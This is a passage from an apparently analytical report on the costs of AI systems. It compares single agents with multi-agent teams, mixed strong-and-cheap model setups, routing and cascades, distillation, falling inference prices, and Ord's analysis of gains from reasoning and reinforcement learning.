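where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A message can't tell its reader more about the answer than the text it came from. The lowest possible error rate for someone who sees C is therefore no higher than for someone who sees only M. Tran and Kiela prove this by imitation. Whoever holds C could write the message M and then answer exactly as its reader would, so any accuracy that is possible with M is also possible with C.

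The theorem assumes that a model reads its context perfectly, but real models often miss things in a long or messy context. Tran and Kiela tested this by giving Qwen3-30B 1,000 thinking tokens and replacing 30%, 50% or 70% of the context with blanks or random words. The single agent was ahead at 30%, but the sequential team was ahead at 70%. When they deleted text or added irrelevant sentences instead, the team never clearly took the lead. Replacing 70% of the words is far harsher than the flaws in an ordinary long document, so the test shows that a team can overtake a single agent but not how often this would happen in real tasks.

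The argument also leaves out computation. The product of two large numbers contains no information beyond the numbers, but a model that has to answer at once does much better if another copy has already worked it out. The same theorem applies to a model's own reasoning, which adds no information to the question but still raises accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result and points out that it doesn't determine whether a debate or a vote will do better with the same tokens. The case for single agents therefore depends on the experiments.

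Messages can add information when the agents start with different evidence, for instance because the material is too long for one context. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by having five agents choose among four candidates. Four criteria that every agent sees favor a wrong candidate. Six others favor the right one, but each agent sees only two of them. A debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a vote without discussion. Both are below the 25% expected from guessing. At least one agent left out some of its own evidence on 94% of the questions. A single copy that saw everything was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, while the debate used about 23,600. Stronger models may share evidence better, but when everything fits into one context, it is much cheaper to give it to one copy.

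### How many agents a fixed budget can support

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams on longer tasks in which agents use tools. The expanded version covers 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five designs, one with a single agent and four with teams. In the independent team design, the agents work separately and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. The other teams have a lead agent, hold a debate, or do both. Averaged over all tests and team designs, the teams did 0.3% worse than the single agent, but the results varied widely between tasks.

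| Task | Single agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) |
| Software issues | 52.2% | 51.1% (lead and debate) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (lead and debate) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations. Crafting in Minecraft is a short chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. The lead agents still divided it, for example by assigning one agent to look up a recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Independent agents did worst, solving 17.0% of the Minecraft tasks, 70% fewer than the single agent.

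Kim and colleagues also measured how the number of turns, each a round of reasoning and response, grows with the number of agents n:

**turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724**

According to this curve, four agents take about 36 turns in total and ten agents about 157, while a single agent took 7.2 on average. The average task had a budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens, which is about 670 per turn for the single agent, 130 for a team of four, and 30, or little more than a sentence, for a team of ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens left to reason with.

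This limit is weaker than it sounds. It comes from a curve fitted to the averages of their designs, and in a direct test of team sizes from one agent to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The limit should also rise with the budget. With 48,000 tokens, a team of ten would have about 300 per turn, whereas the agents that Fu and colleagues ran on GAIA used several hundred thousand tokens per task. A safer conclusion is that coordination takes up a growing share of a fixed budget as the team gets larger.

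The budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues say that all designs had the same total of reasoning tokens. But on their measure of successes per 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 67.7 and the team with a lead scored 21.5. Their success rates were almost the same, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the equal budget covered the agents' reasoning but not the messages they read. If so, the gain on financial analysis also took more compute than the single agent had.

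### How errors spread

People also often quote the paper's reported error amplification of 17.2 times for independent agents and only 4.4 times for teams with a lead. The first figure can't mean that a team of independent agents makes 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent, because a single agent already fails on about half the tasks.

In the expanded version, Kim and colleagues define two separate measures. The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of the extra computing work caused by failures of coordination, based on the tokens in each run's records. The second measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates agree with this. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Teams with a lead failed on 53.7%, almost the same as single agents. After accounting for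 other features of the teams, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between the first measure and success. Their introduction still encourages readers to confuse the two measures, because it explains the 17.2 by saying that individual mistakes cascade to the final output.

Errors do spread when agents talk, though on a smaller scale. Fu and colleagues compared the first expert's answer with the team's final answer on 371 grade-school math problems from one ChatEval run. The team turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into right ones. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of questions after a debate, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

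A simple model explains why discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose each round turns a wrong agent right with probability a and a right agent wrong with probability b, and neither depends on what the other agents think. Over many rounds, the share of agents who are right approaches

**a ÷ (a + b)**

If agents change 20% of their wrong answers to right ones and 10% of their right answers to wrong ones in each round of revision, their accuracy moves toward 67%. Agents that start at 50% therefore improve, and agents that start at 80% get worse. A reliable outside check raises the 67% because it can reject changes from right to wrong.

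Kim and colleagues found a related pattern, in which adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test on software issues and command-line tasks, but the statistical term behind it is no longer clearly significant after they correct for the number of terms they tested. The rule also has exceptions, since debate helped slightly on office tasks, where the single agent already solved 63%, and no team did much better than the single agent on command-line tasks, where it solved 34%.

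### Strong leads with cheap workers

The agents in a team don't all need the same model. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested two-agent teams in which a planner decides what to do and an executor carries out the plan using tools. The executor rereads a growing set of tool results and typically costs about six times as much per task as the planner. Using a cheaper model as the executor therefore saves much more money than using one as the planner.

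Jiang and colleagues tried all 16 pairings of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1. At April 2026 prices, Opus cost $25 per million output tokens and MiniMax $1.60. To judge whether a mixed team was an improvement, they compared it with splitting the tasks between two single-model teams. Suppose a cheap team costs $0.10 per task and solves 40% of its tasks, and a strong team costs $1 per task and solves 70%. Sending half of the tasks to each team costs $0.55 per task on average and solves 55%. A mixed team that also costs $0.55 per task is an improvement only if it solves more than 55%.

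On software tasks, GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax scored 44 points above this line, and swapping their roles put the team 8.1 points below it. Jiang and colleagues' introduction says that reversing this pair lowered the score by 36 points, but their detailed results show that loss for a different pair, Opus planning for GLM. On questions about financial documents, all four models were about equally good, and mixing them made little difference. Overall, mixed teams matched the best single-model team while cutting the cost by a factor of 1.4 to 12. The twelvefold saving involved running an open model on rented chips, at a price that assumes the chips stay as busy as they were during the test. Every system in this comparison was a team, so the results can help in choosing models for a team but not in deciding whether to use a team.

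*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with a single agent on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a working program, which it can run but not read, and its documentation, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6, from Sol, the strongest, through Terra to the cheap Luna. All-Sol teams beat a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. Most also took longer, so the speedup that Anthropic saw in web research did not carry over.

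To see where workers were most useful, Samway and colleagues told the lead to use them only for planning, only for writing code, only for testing, or for all three. Planning here means running the original program to find out how it behaves. In all of these teams, Sol was the lead and waited for its workers to finish. The table gives the gain in score over a single Sol agent for each extra $100 spent across the benchmark.

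| Workers | Points gained per extra $100 |
|---|---|
| Sol, for all three stages | 1.4 |
| Sol, for planning only | 3.8 |
| Luna, for planning only | 51.0 |
| Luna, for writing code only | −12.0 |

Using Sol workers only for planning scored as well as using them at every stage, at half the cost. Cheap planners were far better value, but cheap programmers lowered the score below that of Sol working alone because the lead had to fit their code together. Cheap testers made almost no difference. When the lead kept working while its workers ran, a team with Luna planners got 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of the extra cost. That is about 3.4 times the all-Sol team's gain per extra dollar, which is still good value but much less than the 13 times in the table.

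Samway and colleagues found that adding planners kept helping up to the largest team they tried. Sixteen Luna planners led by Sol came within 1.4 points of a team of about five Sol agents at 70% lower cost, though this test was run only once. Those 17 copies scored 7.1% higher than one Sol agent, a far smaller gain than the number of copies would suggest. Adding programmers and testers stopped helping beyond four, and letting the workers message each other freely either made no difference or hurt. A strong lead mattered more than the number of workers. A Terra lead with Luna workers scored 10.3% below Sol on its own.

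These teams had larger budgets than the single agent. Samway and colleagues kept every model at medium reasoning effort and didn't test whether a single Sol agent with three to seven times the budget could do as well by thinking longer or making several attempts. Their comparisons between teams are more informative than their comparison with the single agent, though the teams' budgets also differed. Planning may also be unusually valuable on ProgramBench, because agents have to discover what the program does. On a smaller test that supplied the layout of the code in advance, workers were most useful for writing code.

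Kim and colleagues found the opposite in web research, where a strong model was more useful as a worker than as the lead. With Anthropic's models, a weak lead with strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% for an all-strong team. With OpenAI's and Google's models, however, mixed teams under a lead did worse than all-strong teams. The workers' tasks may explain the difference from ProgramBench. A web researcher has to judge which pages to trust and passes on only a summary, so the lead can't easily catch its mistakes. A worker that runs a program and reports the output has fewer chances to make mistakes.

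A strong model can also review the work of cheap ones, but the evidence for this is limited. In a small trial, Jiang and colleagues added a verifier between the planner and the executor. The verifier raised accuracy by up to 9.4% over the best team of two at a similar cost.

### Routing tasks by difficulty

A company can also mix models without putting them in a team, by sending easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. A router estimates each task's difficulty in advance. A cascade gives every task to the cheap model first and sends only the failures to the strong one. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the cheap model can solve 60 at $0.10 each and the strong model can solve all 100 at $1 each.

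| Method | Cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | $100.00 | 100 |
| Perfect router | $46.00 | 100 |
| Router that misjudges one task in ten | $47.80 | 96 |
| Cascade with free checks | $50.00 | 100 |

The imperfect router sends six easy tasks to the strong model, which wastes a little money, and four hard ones to the cheap model, which gets them wrong. Without a check, the company wouldn't know which four answers are wrong. The cascade avoids those mistakes but depends on checking every answer from the cheap model. If a person checks them at $2 each, the company pays $200 for the first round alone, twice the cost of using the strong model for everything.

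The saving also depends on how many tasks the cheap model can solve. If it could solve only 5 of the 100, the cascade would cost $105, more than using the strong model from the start. Real savings are usually smaller than in the example, because strong models often fail on the same tasks as cheap ones. A cascade also works within a single model, as in Sun and colleagues' method, which tries the lowest reasoning effort first.

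Routing can also happen inside a team, one part of a task at a time. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a trained planner that splits a task and assigns the parts to a pool of up to six different models. The planner needs no further training when the pool changes, which is useful when new models come out every few weeks. It can assign three different models to one part of a task but not three copies of the strongest, so it can't choose strength over variety when the budget allows three attempts.

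## How a capability moves into cheaper models

A company that sends easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model has to keep redrawing the line between them, because the cheap models keep improving. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a version of the graduate-level science test. In early 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached a score of 75% at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, the cheap GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less. (The date they give for o3, January 31, 2025, is when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, so the first figure may belong to that model.)

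### Distillation step by step

In distillation, a developer uses a strong model, the teacher, to write training text for a smaller one, the student. The developer first collects questions of the kind the student should handle. The teacher answers them, usually writing out its reasoning, and a checker removes the wrong answers if the questions allow one. The student then trains on the rest as it would on any other text, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make each token that the teacher wrote more likely. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of q, the penalty is:

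**−ln(q)**

The student's penalty is 0.69 if it gave the teacher's token a 50% chance, and 3.0 if it gave that token a 5% chance. Over millions of answers, lowering the average penalty pushes the student toward the teacher's way of working through a problem.

A developer who owns the teacher can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave one word a 60% chance and another 35%, the student learns that both were reasonable. Someone who only buys the teacher's answers usually sees only the chosen word.

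The student only has to learn to write solutions that the teacher has already found, so it is worth running the teacher many times on each problem. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts, at $1 per attempt, and a program can check the answers for free. Collecting one good solution to each of 10,000 such problems costs about $1 million. The developer pays this once, so if people then use the student 100 million times, it adds one cent to each use. A buyer who used the teacher the same way to get one answer would pay about $100.

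In principle, a developer could repeat this by having a model think for a long time to produce good answers, then training the next model on them so that it produces better ones. The philosopher Toby Ord described this loop as a way around limits on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cheap inference has put the conditions for it in place, but that public data can't show whether any company is doing it.

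### Small models trained on more text

Training a small model for longer can also make it match a larger one. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out which model size gives the best result for a given amount of training compute. Their rule, named after their Chinchilla model, calls for around 20 tokens of training text per parameter, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

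Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. A model with N parameters takes about 6N FLOP for each token it trains on and 2N for each token it processes in use, so its compute over its lifetime is:

**6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens in use**

In one published example, a developer wants the quality of a 13B model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use. Processing those tokens takes 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP with the 13B model and 2.8 × 10^22 with a 7B model. The 7B model needs about 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more training to reach the same quality, so the net saving is 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total.

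By this arithmetic, the extra training pays for itself after about 600 billion tokens. At 19 trillion tokens a day, Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's usage in 2025, that would take less than an hour. Better models have a higher break-even point, but Sardana and colleagues still found a 28% saving for a developer who wants the quality of a 30B model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. The best choice in that case is a 13.6B model with 2.84 times as much training text.

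These estimated savings are probably too high. Sardana and colleagues calculated them with the original Chinchilla formula, and their experiments suggest this formula overstates the value of extra text for a small model. They trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. More text always helped, but at the high end of that range, the same improvement took exponentially more text.

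Developers seem to have moved toward smaller models for a given amount of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared models' sizes with the sizes the Chinchilla rule recommends for their training compute. The ratio of actual to recommended size fell by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months.

### Shorter reasoning and faster serving

A capability can also get cheaper without moving to a smaller model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that later models often need fewer tokens for the same result. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 did as well at low effort with about 5 million.

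GPT-5.2 used nearly nine times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each of its tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. It was cheaper overall, despite the higher price per token, because it wrote less. Epoch AI also mentions that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Faster serving lowers the cost of each token. In one technique, speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it would not have written, and replaces that one. The large model still does the arithmetic for every token, but the chips fetch its parameters from memory once for several tokens instead of once for each. Other techniques compress the stored text or let the model attend to only part of it.

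These improvements change different terms in the formula for counting workers. Distillation and longer training lower the compute per token, and shorter reasoning lowers the tokens per human-equivalent day. Speculative decoding raises the daily compute a company can use by bringing its chips closer to their rated speed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips reach only 5% to 30% of that speed.

### Why small budgets might keep catching up

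Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, offer a theoretical reason to expect cheap models to converge on expensive ones. They start with two developers who have the same training budget. Better chips and better methods multiply what a dollar of training buys by about 3.9 a year for both of them. One keeps its spending constant, while the other also spends about 3.6 times more every year. A model's average penalty for predicting text follows the curve

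**penalty = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)**

where C is the training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute takes the penalty below 1.7. As the big spender's models get close to that floor, more money improves them less and less, while the other developer's models still have plenty of room to improve. With these numbers, the gap grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years, it is less than half as wide as it was at its peak.

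They expect even faster convergence for someone who only runs models. They assume that, at a fixed price per token, the effective size of the model a user can run grows ninefold each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times larger is trained with 100 times the compute, so a user with a small budget can soon afford the equivalent of the best model.

Their data support this only partly. Models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had been closing in on the best scores, but when they compared models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen. They acknowledge that the argument applies to models that learn from the same human text. Frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which can teach skills that this text doesn't contain, so the curve may be a poor guide to the newest models.

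### How fast the cost falls

Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 a year, at the bottom of that range. If a task costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, two years later it would cost $500 at the fastest rate and $2,000 at the slowest.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found the same range using a large set of recorded prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly, and others found that they fell faster.

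| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test, using models that offered the best value | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests | 13 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cheapest way to reach a given score on a combined index | 73 times (median) |
| Zhu | List price per token of all models on sale, adjusted for capability | About 1.7 times |

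The estimates disagree partly because costs fall faster for newer capabilities. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern on GPQA, where the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average therefore depends on how many new capabilities it includes.

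Roodman and Bye's rate also varied by type of task. It was a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics and 7 to 10 on chess and other game puzzles.

Some estimates are also sensitive to a few unusual models. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, by multiplying each model's output price by the number of tokens it writes. He then tracked how fast that cost fell for the cheapest model above each of several score levels. The median fall was 73-fold a year, while an average weighted toward the levels with the most precise trends was 32,000-fold. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, was so expensive that it distorted the trend for one level. Leaving out that level cut the average to 27-fold, so the average is too unstable to be much use for forecasting.

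An older Epoch AI estimate had prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. It used the price per token, which doesn't account for how many tokens reasoning models write, and Epoch AI now says the estimate is poor evidence for such models.

Zhu's estimate covers the whole market. The other three follow the cheapest models that are good enough, so they assume a buyer who always switches to the best deal. Zhu scored the capability of 500 models using 64 tests and estimated how the list price for a given capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. It fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Most sellers rarely changed a model's price once it was on sale, and an index that tracks only each model's own price fell 7% a year.

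This decline came in steps as new models arrived. Half of it happened in February and September 2025. Most of the September drop came from two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, so the annual rate depends on which months one includes. Starting a month later lowers the annual decline to about 35%, and adding August 2026 raises it to about 52%.

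The cheapest good models in Zhu's data also got cheaper slowly, so Zhu's lower figure isn't mainly a result of covering the whole market. The lowest price per token fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and by a factor of about 2.3 among those above the 75th percentile. Zhu notes that the estimates from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues come from other periods and capability levels. Zhu's prices are also per token, so they leave out any saving from shorter reasoning.

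Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to the cost per success from earlier, but had too little data to show whether that price had fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The series also included only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest for their performance. The result doesn't contradict Epoch AI's rate of 13 times a year, but nobody has confirmed that rate outside test scores.

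### Prices and compute

Prices can also fall because a seller accepts a smaller margin or buys cheaper chips. Fortune (2026) reports that effective prices fell 38% for OpenAI's models and 22% for Anthropic's in the weeks after August 1, amid strong competition. The two companies probably did not cut the compute per token that much so quickly.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They looked at open models, which many companies can run, so prices should stay close to the cost of the chips. They measured how quickly these models got cheaper at a fixed score and divided the result by the fall in hardware prices. That left a price drop of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better methods, including distillation. Better hardware and stronger competition would explain the rest of the price drop.

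The threefold figure is the best guide to what a fixed stock of chips can do. If it holds, the same chips could do about three times as much of the same work a year later, not 13 times. The figure is rough because it assumes that open models are sold near cost and uses an average trend for chip prices. The early price fall of 75 times a year may be even further from the change in compute, because the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors catch up. Roodman and Bye suggest this explanation, but Epoch AI didn't test it, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article about the full study.

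### The best model keeps getting more expensive

Using the newest models has become more expensive, even as the cost of matching last year's capability has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running frontier models on their tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA coincided with higher spending on inference. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 at its high setting cost about $3,000 per task in December 2024 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles.

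Ord had argued that this burden will last, since the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs, which cost money every time the model runs. Epoch AI replied that the high cost of any particular capability is temporary. Both can be right, because a buyer who wants a fixed capability pays less each year, while one who always uses the best model may well pay more.

Models available at the same time can therefore differ widely in price. According to Semafor's *AI price war begins*, Anthropic's Claude Fable costs roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4. The gap can be much smaller between models from the same company. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 costs $3.14 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, about 50% more than Claude Opus 5. In The Brooks Review's *How much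 intelligence does a dollar actually buy?* (2026), Fable scores 60 and Opus 61, although Fable's output tokens cost twice as much.

DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 in the same comparison. It wrote about 78,000 tokens per task, more than twice as many as Fable, but at $0.28 per million they cost only about 2 cents. Fable's output cost about $1.60, roughly 73 times as much. The ratio is approximate because the Brooks Review, a personal site, inferred several of the token counts and left out input tokens.

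### Where cheaper models fall short

Epoch AI cautions that heavily distilled models seem to be more brittle, meaning that they fail more easily on tasks unlike the ones they trained on. It cites no experiment, but a plausible explanation is that a student learns from the teacher's answers to a particular set of questions. If those questions resemble a well-known test, the student can match the teacher on that test without matching it on unfamiliar work. Epoch AI also thinks distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which would make the measured fall in cost faster than the real one.

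This could badly mislead a buyer. Suppose a cheap model and a strong one both score 80% on a test, but the cheap model succeeds only 20% of the time on the buyer's own tasks. At the earlier example's prices of $0.10 per attempt and $2 per check, the buyer would expect to pay about $2.60 per success based on the test score, but would actually pay $10.50. The strong model, at $1 per attempt, would cost $3.75 per success if it also succeeded 80% of the time on those tasks.

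Zhu found signs of a related problem on six of nine older tests, where models released in different years scored differently from what their general ability would predict, in a pattern consistent with test questions leaking into the training data. Leaving out those six tests barely changed the ranking of the models, but with two of Zhu's three statistical methods, it lowered the estimated yearly fall in price from more than twofold to about 1.4- or 1.5-fold. A test can therefore rank models correctly but give a wrong measure of how much better one is than another. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Epoch AI thinks training models for the tests can't explain the whole decline in cost.

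Stronger models also keep their advantage longer on work with many steps. In the calculations in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the bigger spender stayed ahead for more years when a task required several correct answers instead of one.

There may also be a size below which no training method gives a model broad skills. Epoch AI thinks this is likely for agents. De Vries had estimated the limit at about 30% of the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Sardana and colleagues tested that estimate and found no such limit, since their models kept improving with more text. But their largest model had only 6 billion parameters, and they tried the most extreme ratio of text to parameters only on their smallest model, which had 150 million.

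They also judged the models mainly by their average penalty on text, which could keep falling even if a model never learned a rare skill. Ruiloba Portilla cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which common tasks used up a small model's capacity, and it never learned the rare, complex ones, even with unlimited data. Similarly, the small models in the Spelling Bee experiment could reject bad words but couldn't think of enough good ones. If de Vries is right about the limit and models keep shrinking at the rate Ruiloba Portilla measured, a model line that starts at the Chinchilla size would reach the limit in a little over two years.

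## What reasoning models did to the compute per human-equivalent hour

Toby Ord's claim that AI will stay expensive to run depends on what happened when companies began training models to reason. A reasoning model can write thirty times as many tokens on a question as the model it came from. If doing the equivalent of an hour of human work now takes thirty times the compute, the same chips can run only a thirtieth as many AI workers. But higher compute use doesn't prove that each hour's worth of work takes more compute, because the models may also be doing more work.

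### Why the bill for a task grows

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026), writing for Redwood Research, separates two reasons for rising bills. An AI may be completing larger tasks, which would also have taken a person longer, or it may be using more compute on a task that would take a person the same time as before. Epoch AI's reply to Ord adds a third possibility, that reinforcement learning lets a model do tasks it could not do before with any amount of compute. The table uses invented numbers to show how each change affects the tokens used per human-equivalent hour.

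| What changes | Old model | New model | Tokens per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking on the same one-hour task | 0.5 million | 2 million | Rise from 0.5 million to 2 million |
| A longer task | 0.5 million for one hour of work | 4 million for eight hours of work | Stay at 0.5 million |
| An eight-hour task that the old model always fails | No success at any budget | 40 million | Fall from infinity to 5 million |

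The compute per human-equivalent hour rises only when a model thinks longer on the same task. The new eight-hour task takes ten times as much compute per hour as the easy one, but this is not an increase, because earlier models could not do that task.

An average over all of a model's work can hide a fall in the cost of tasks that older models could already do. Suppose an old model does one-hour tasks for $2 each. A new model does them for $1 and can also do eight-hour tasks at $10 an hour. A company that gives the new model eight of the short tasks and one of the long ones pays $88 for 16 hours of work, or $5.50 an hour. Its average cost per hour has almost tripled, although the one-hour tasks now cost half as much.

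### How much of the gain came from longer outputs

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to measure how much reasoning models gain from thinking for longer. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Anthropic had started from.

Sonnet 3.7's scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ord extended this line back to the number of tokens that the older model used. He attributed the gap between the line and the older model's score at that point to reinforcement learning improving results at the same number of tokens, and the rest of the gain to longer outputs.

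| Test | Gain with the same tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The gain on MATH took up to 30 times as many tokens, and the gain on GPQA Diamond took more than ten times as many. The extra tokens went to longer thinking on the same problems, which take a person as long to solve as before. If the older model had scored 50% on MATH and the newer one had scored 84% with 30 times the tokens, each right answer would have taken about 18 times as many tokens.

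Ho and Berg of Epoch AI credited about half of the gain to the training itself. They estimated the effect of training without extra tokens by using Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking turned off. But the model's answers still contained about twice as much written reasoning as the older model's, so some of the gain they credited to training came from the extra length.

In Ord's split, the 82% is the part of the gain that requires extra compute on every use. It doesn't measure how much the training mattered. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use a long chain of steps, so the older model would probably have gained much less from thirty times as many tokens. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one company.

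A user who doesn't want to pay for longer outputs can turn the reasoning effort down. Sonnet 3.7 still scored 4 to 9 points higher than the older model on these tests when both used the same number of tokens.

### Ten thousand against a hundred

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares the returns to reinforcement learning compute with the returns to inference compute, which a model uses to answer. It starts from two graphs of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. Using about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using about 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

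The second line is about half as steep, so it takes twice as many orders of magnitude to climb the same distance. An increase from 20% to 80% would then take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The rule in general is:

**increase in reinforcement learning ≈ (increase in inference)²**

By this rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as many tokens.

The factor of 10,000 is a round number. Going from 33% to 66% over two orders of magnitude is a gain of 16.5 points for each, so a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4,300. Ord also uses a graph from OpenAI's launch of o3, in which the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude. That gives a factor of about 7,400 for 60 points. Either factor supports his broader point that reinforcement learning gives much less for each extra order of magnitude of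 compute than inference does.

Ord's comparison of later models is weaker support for the rule. On a software test and on GPQA Diamond, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. This fits the rule if OpenAI used ten times as much reinforcement learning for GPT-5 as for o3, but Ord has no published figure for that and infers it from the pattern he is testing. GPT-5 may also have improved for other reasons.

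Scaling up reinforcement learning at first added little to total training compute because developers had used so little of it. If it took 1% as much compute as pre-training for o1 and 10% for o3, the tenfold increase would have raised total training compute by only about 9%, while getting the same improvement from longer thinking would have tripled the compute used for every answer. But xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that level, another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord concludes that the gains available from reinforcement learning for little extra compute are nearly exhausted, and that most further gains from adding compute will have to come from longer outputs.

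He also estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This assumes that 100 times as much training compute is worth 1,000 times as much inference, a rate he attributes to both Jones and Epoch AI. But in Hex, Jones found that 10 times as much training compute was worth 15 times as much inference, so 100 times as much would be worth 225 times. Using 225 lowers the estimate from a million, which is 1,000 squared, to about 50,000. Even with this correction, the increase would be far too large for a company that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

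Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the 10,000 figure is based on little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 graphs, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study, performance rose more than twice as steeply with extra compute under a method called Scaled RL as under GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, although the study used much less compute than o1 or o3. If a developer could double the slope in Ord's graph, 100 times as much reinforcement learning would improve performance as much as 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI added that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently when it was a small part of training costs.

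Epoch AI partly agrees with Ord. It accepts that when a model can already solve a task, adding inference compute is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. It also accepts that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting a model use longer outputs, since harder tasks often need more steps. Ord has shown that early reasoning models gained mostly from writing longer outputs, but he has not shown that reinforcement learning must always give such poor returns.

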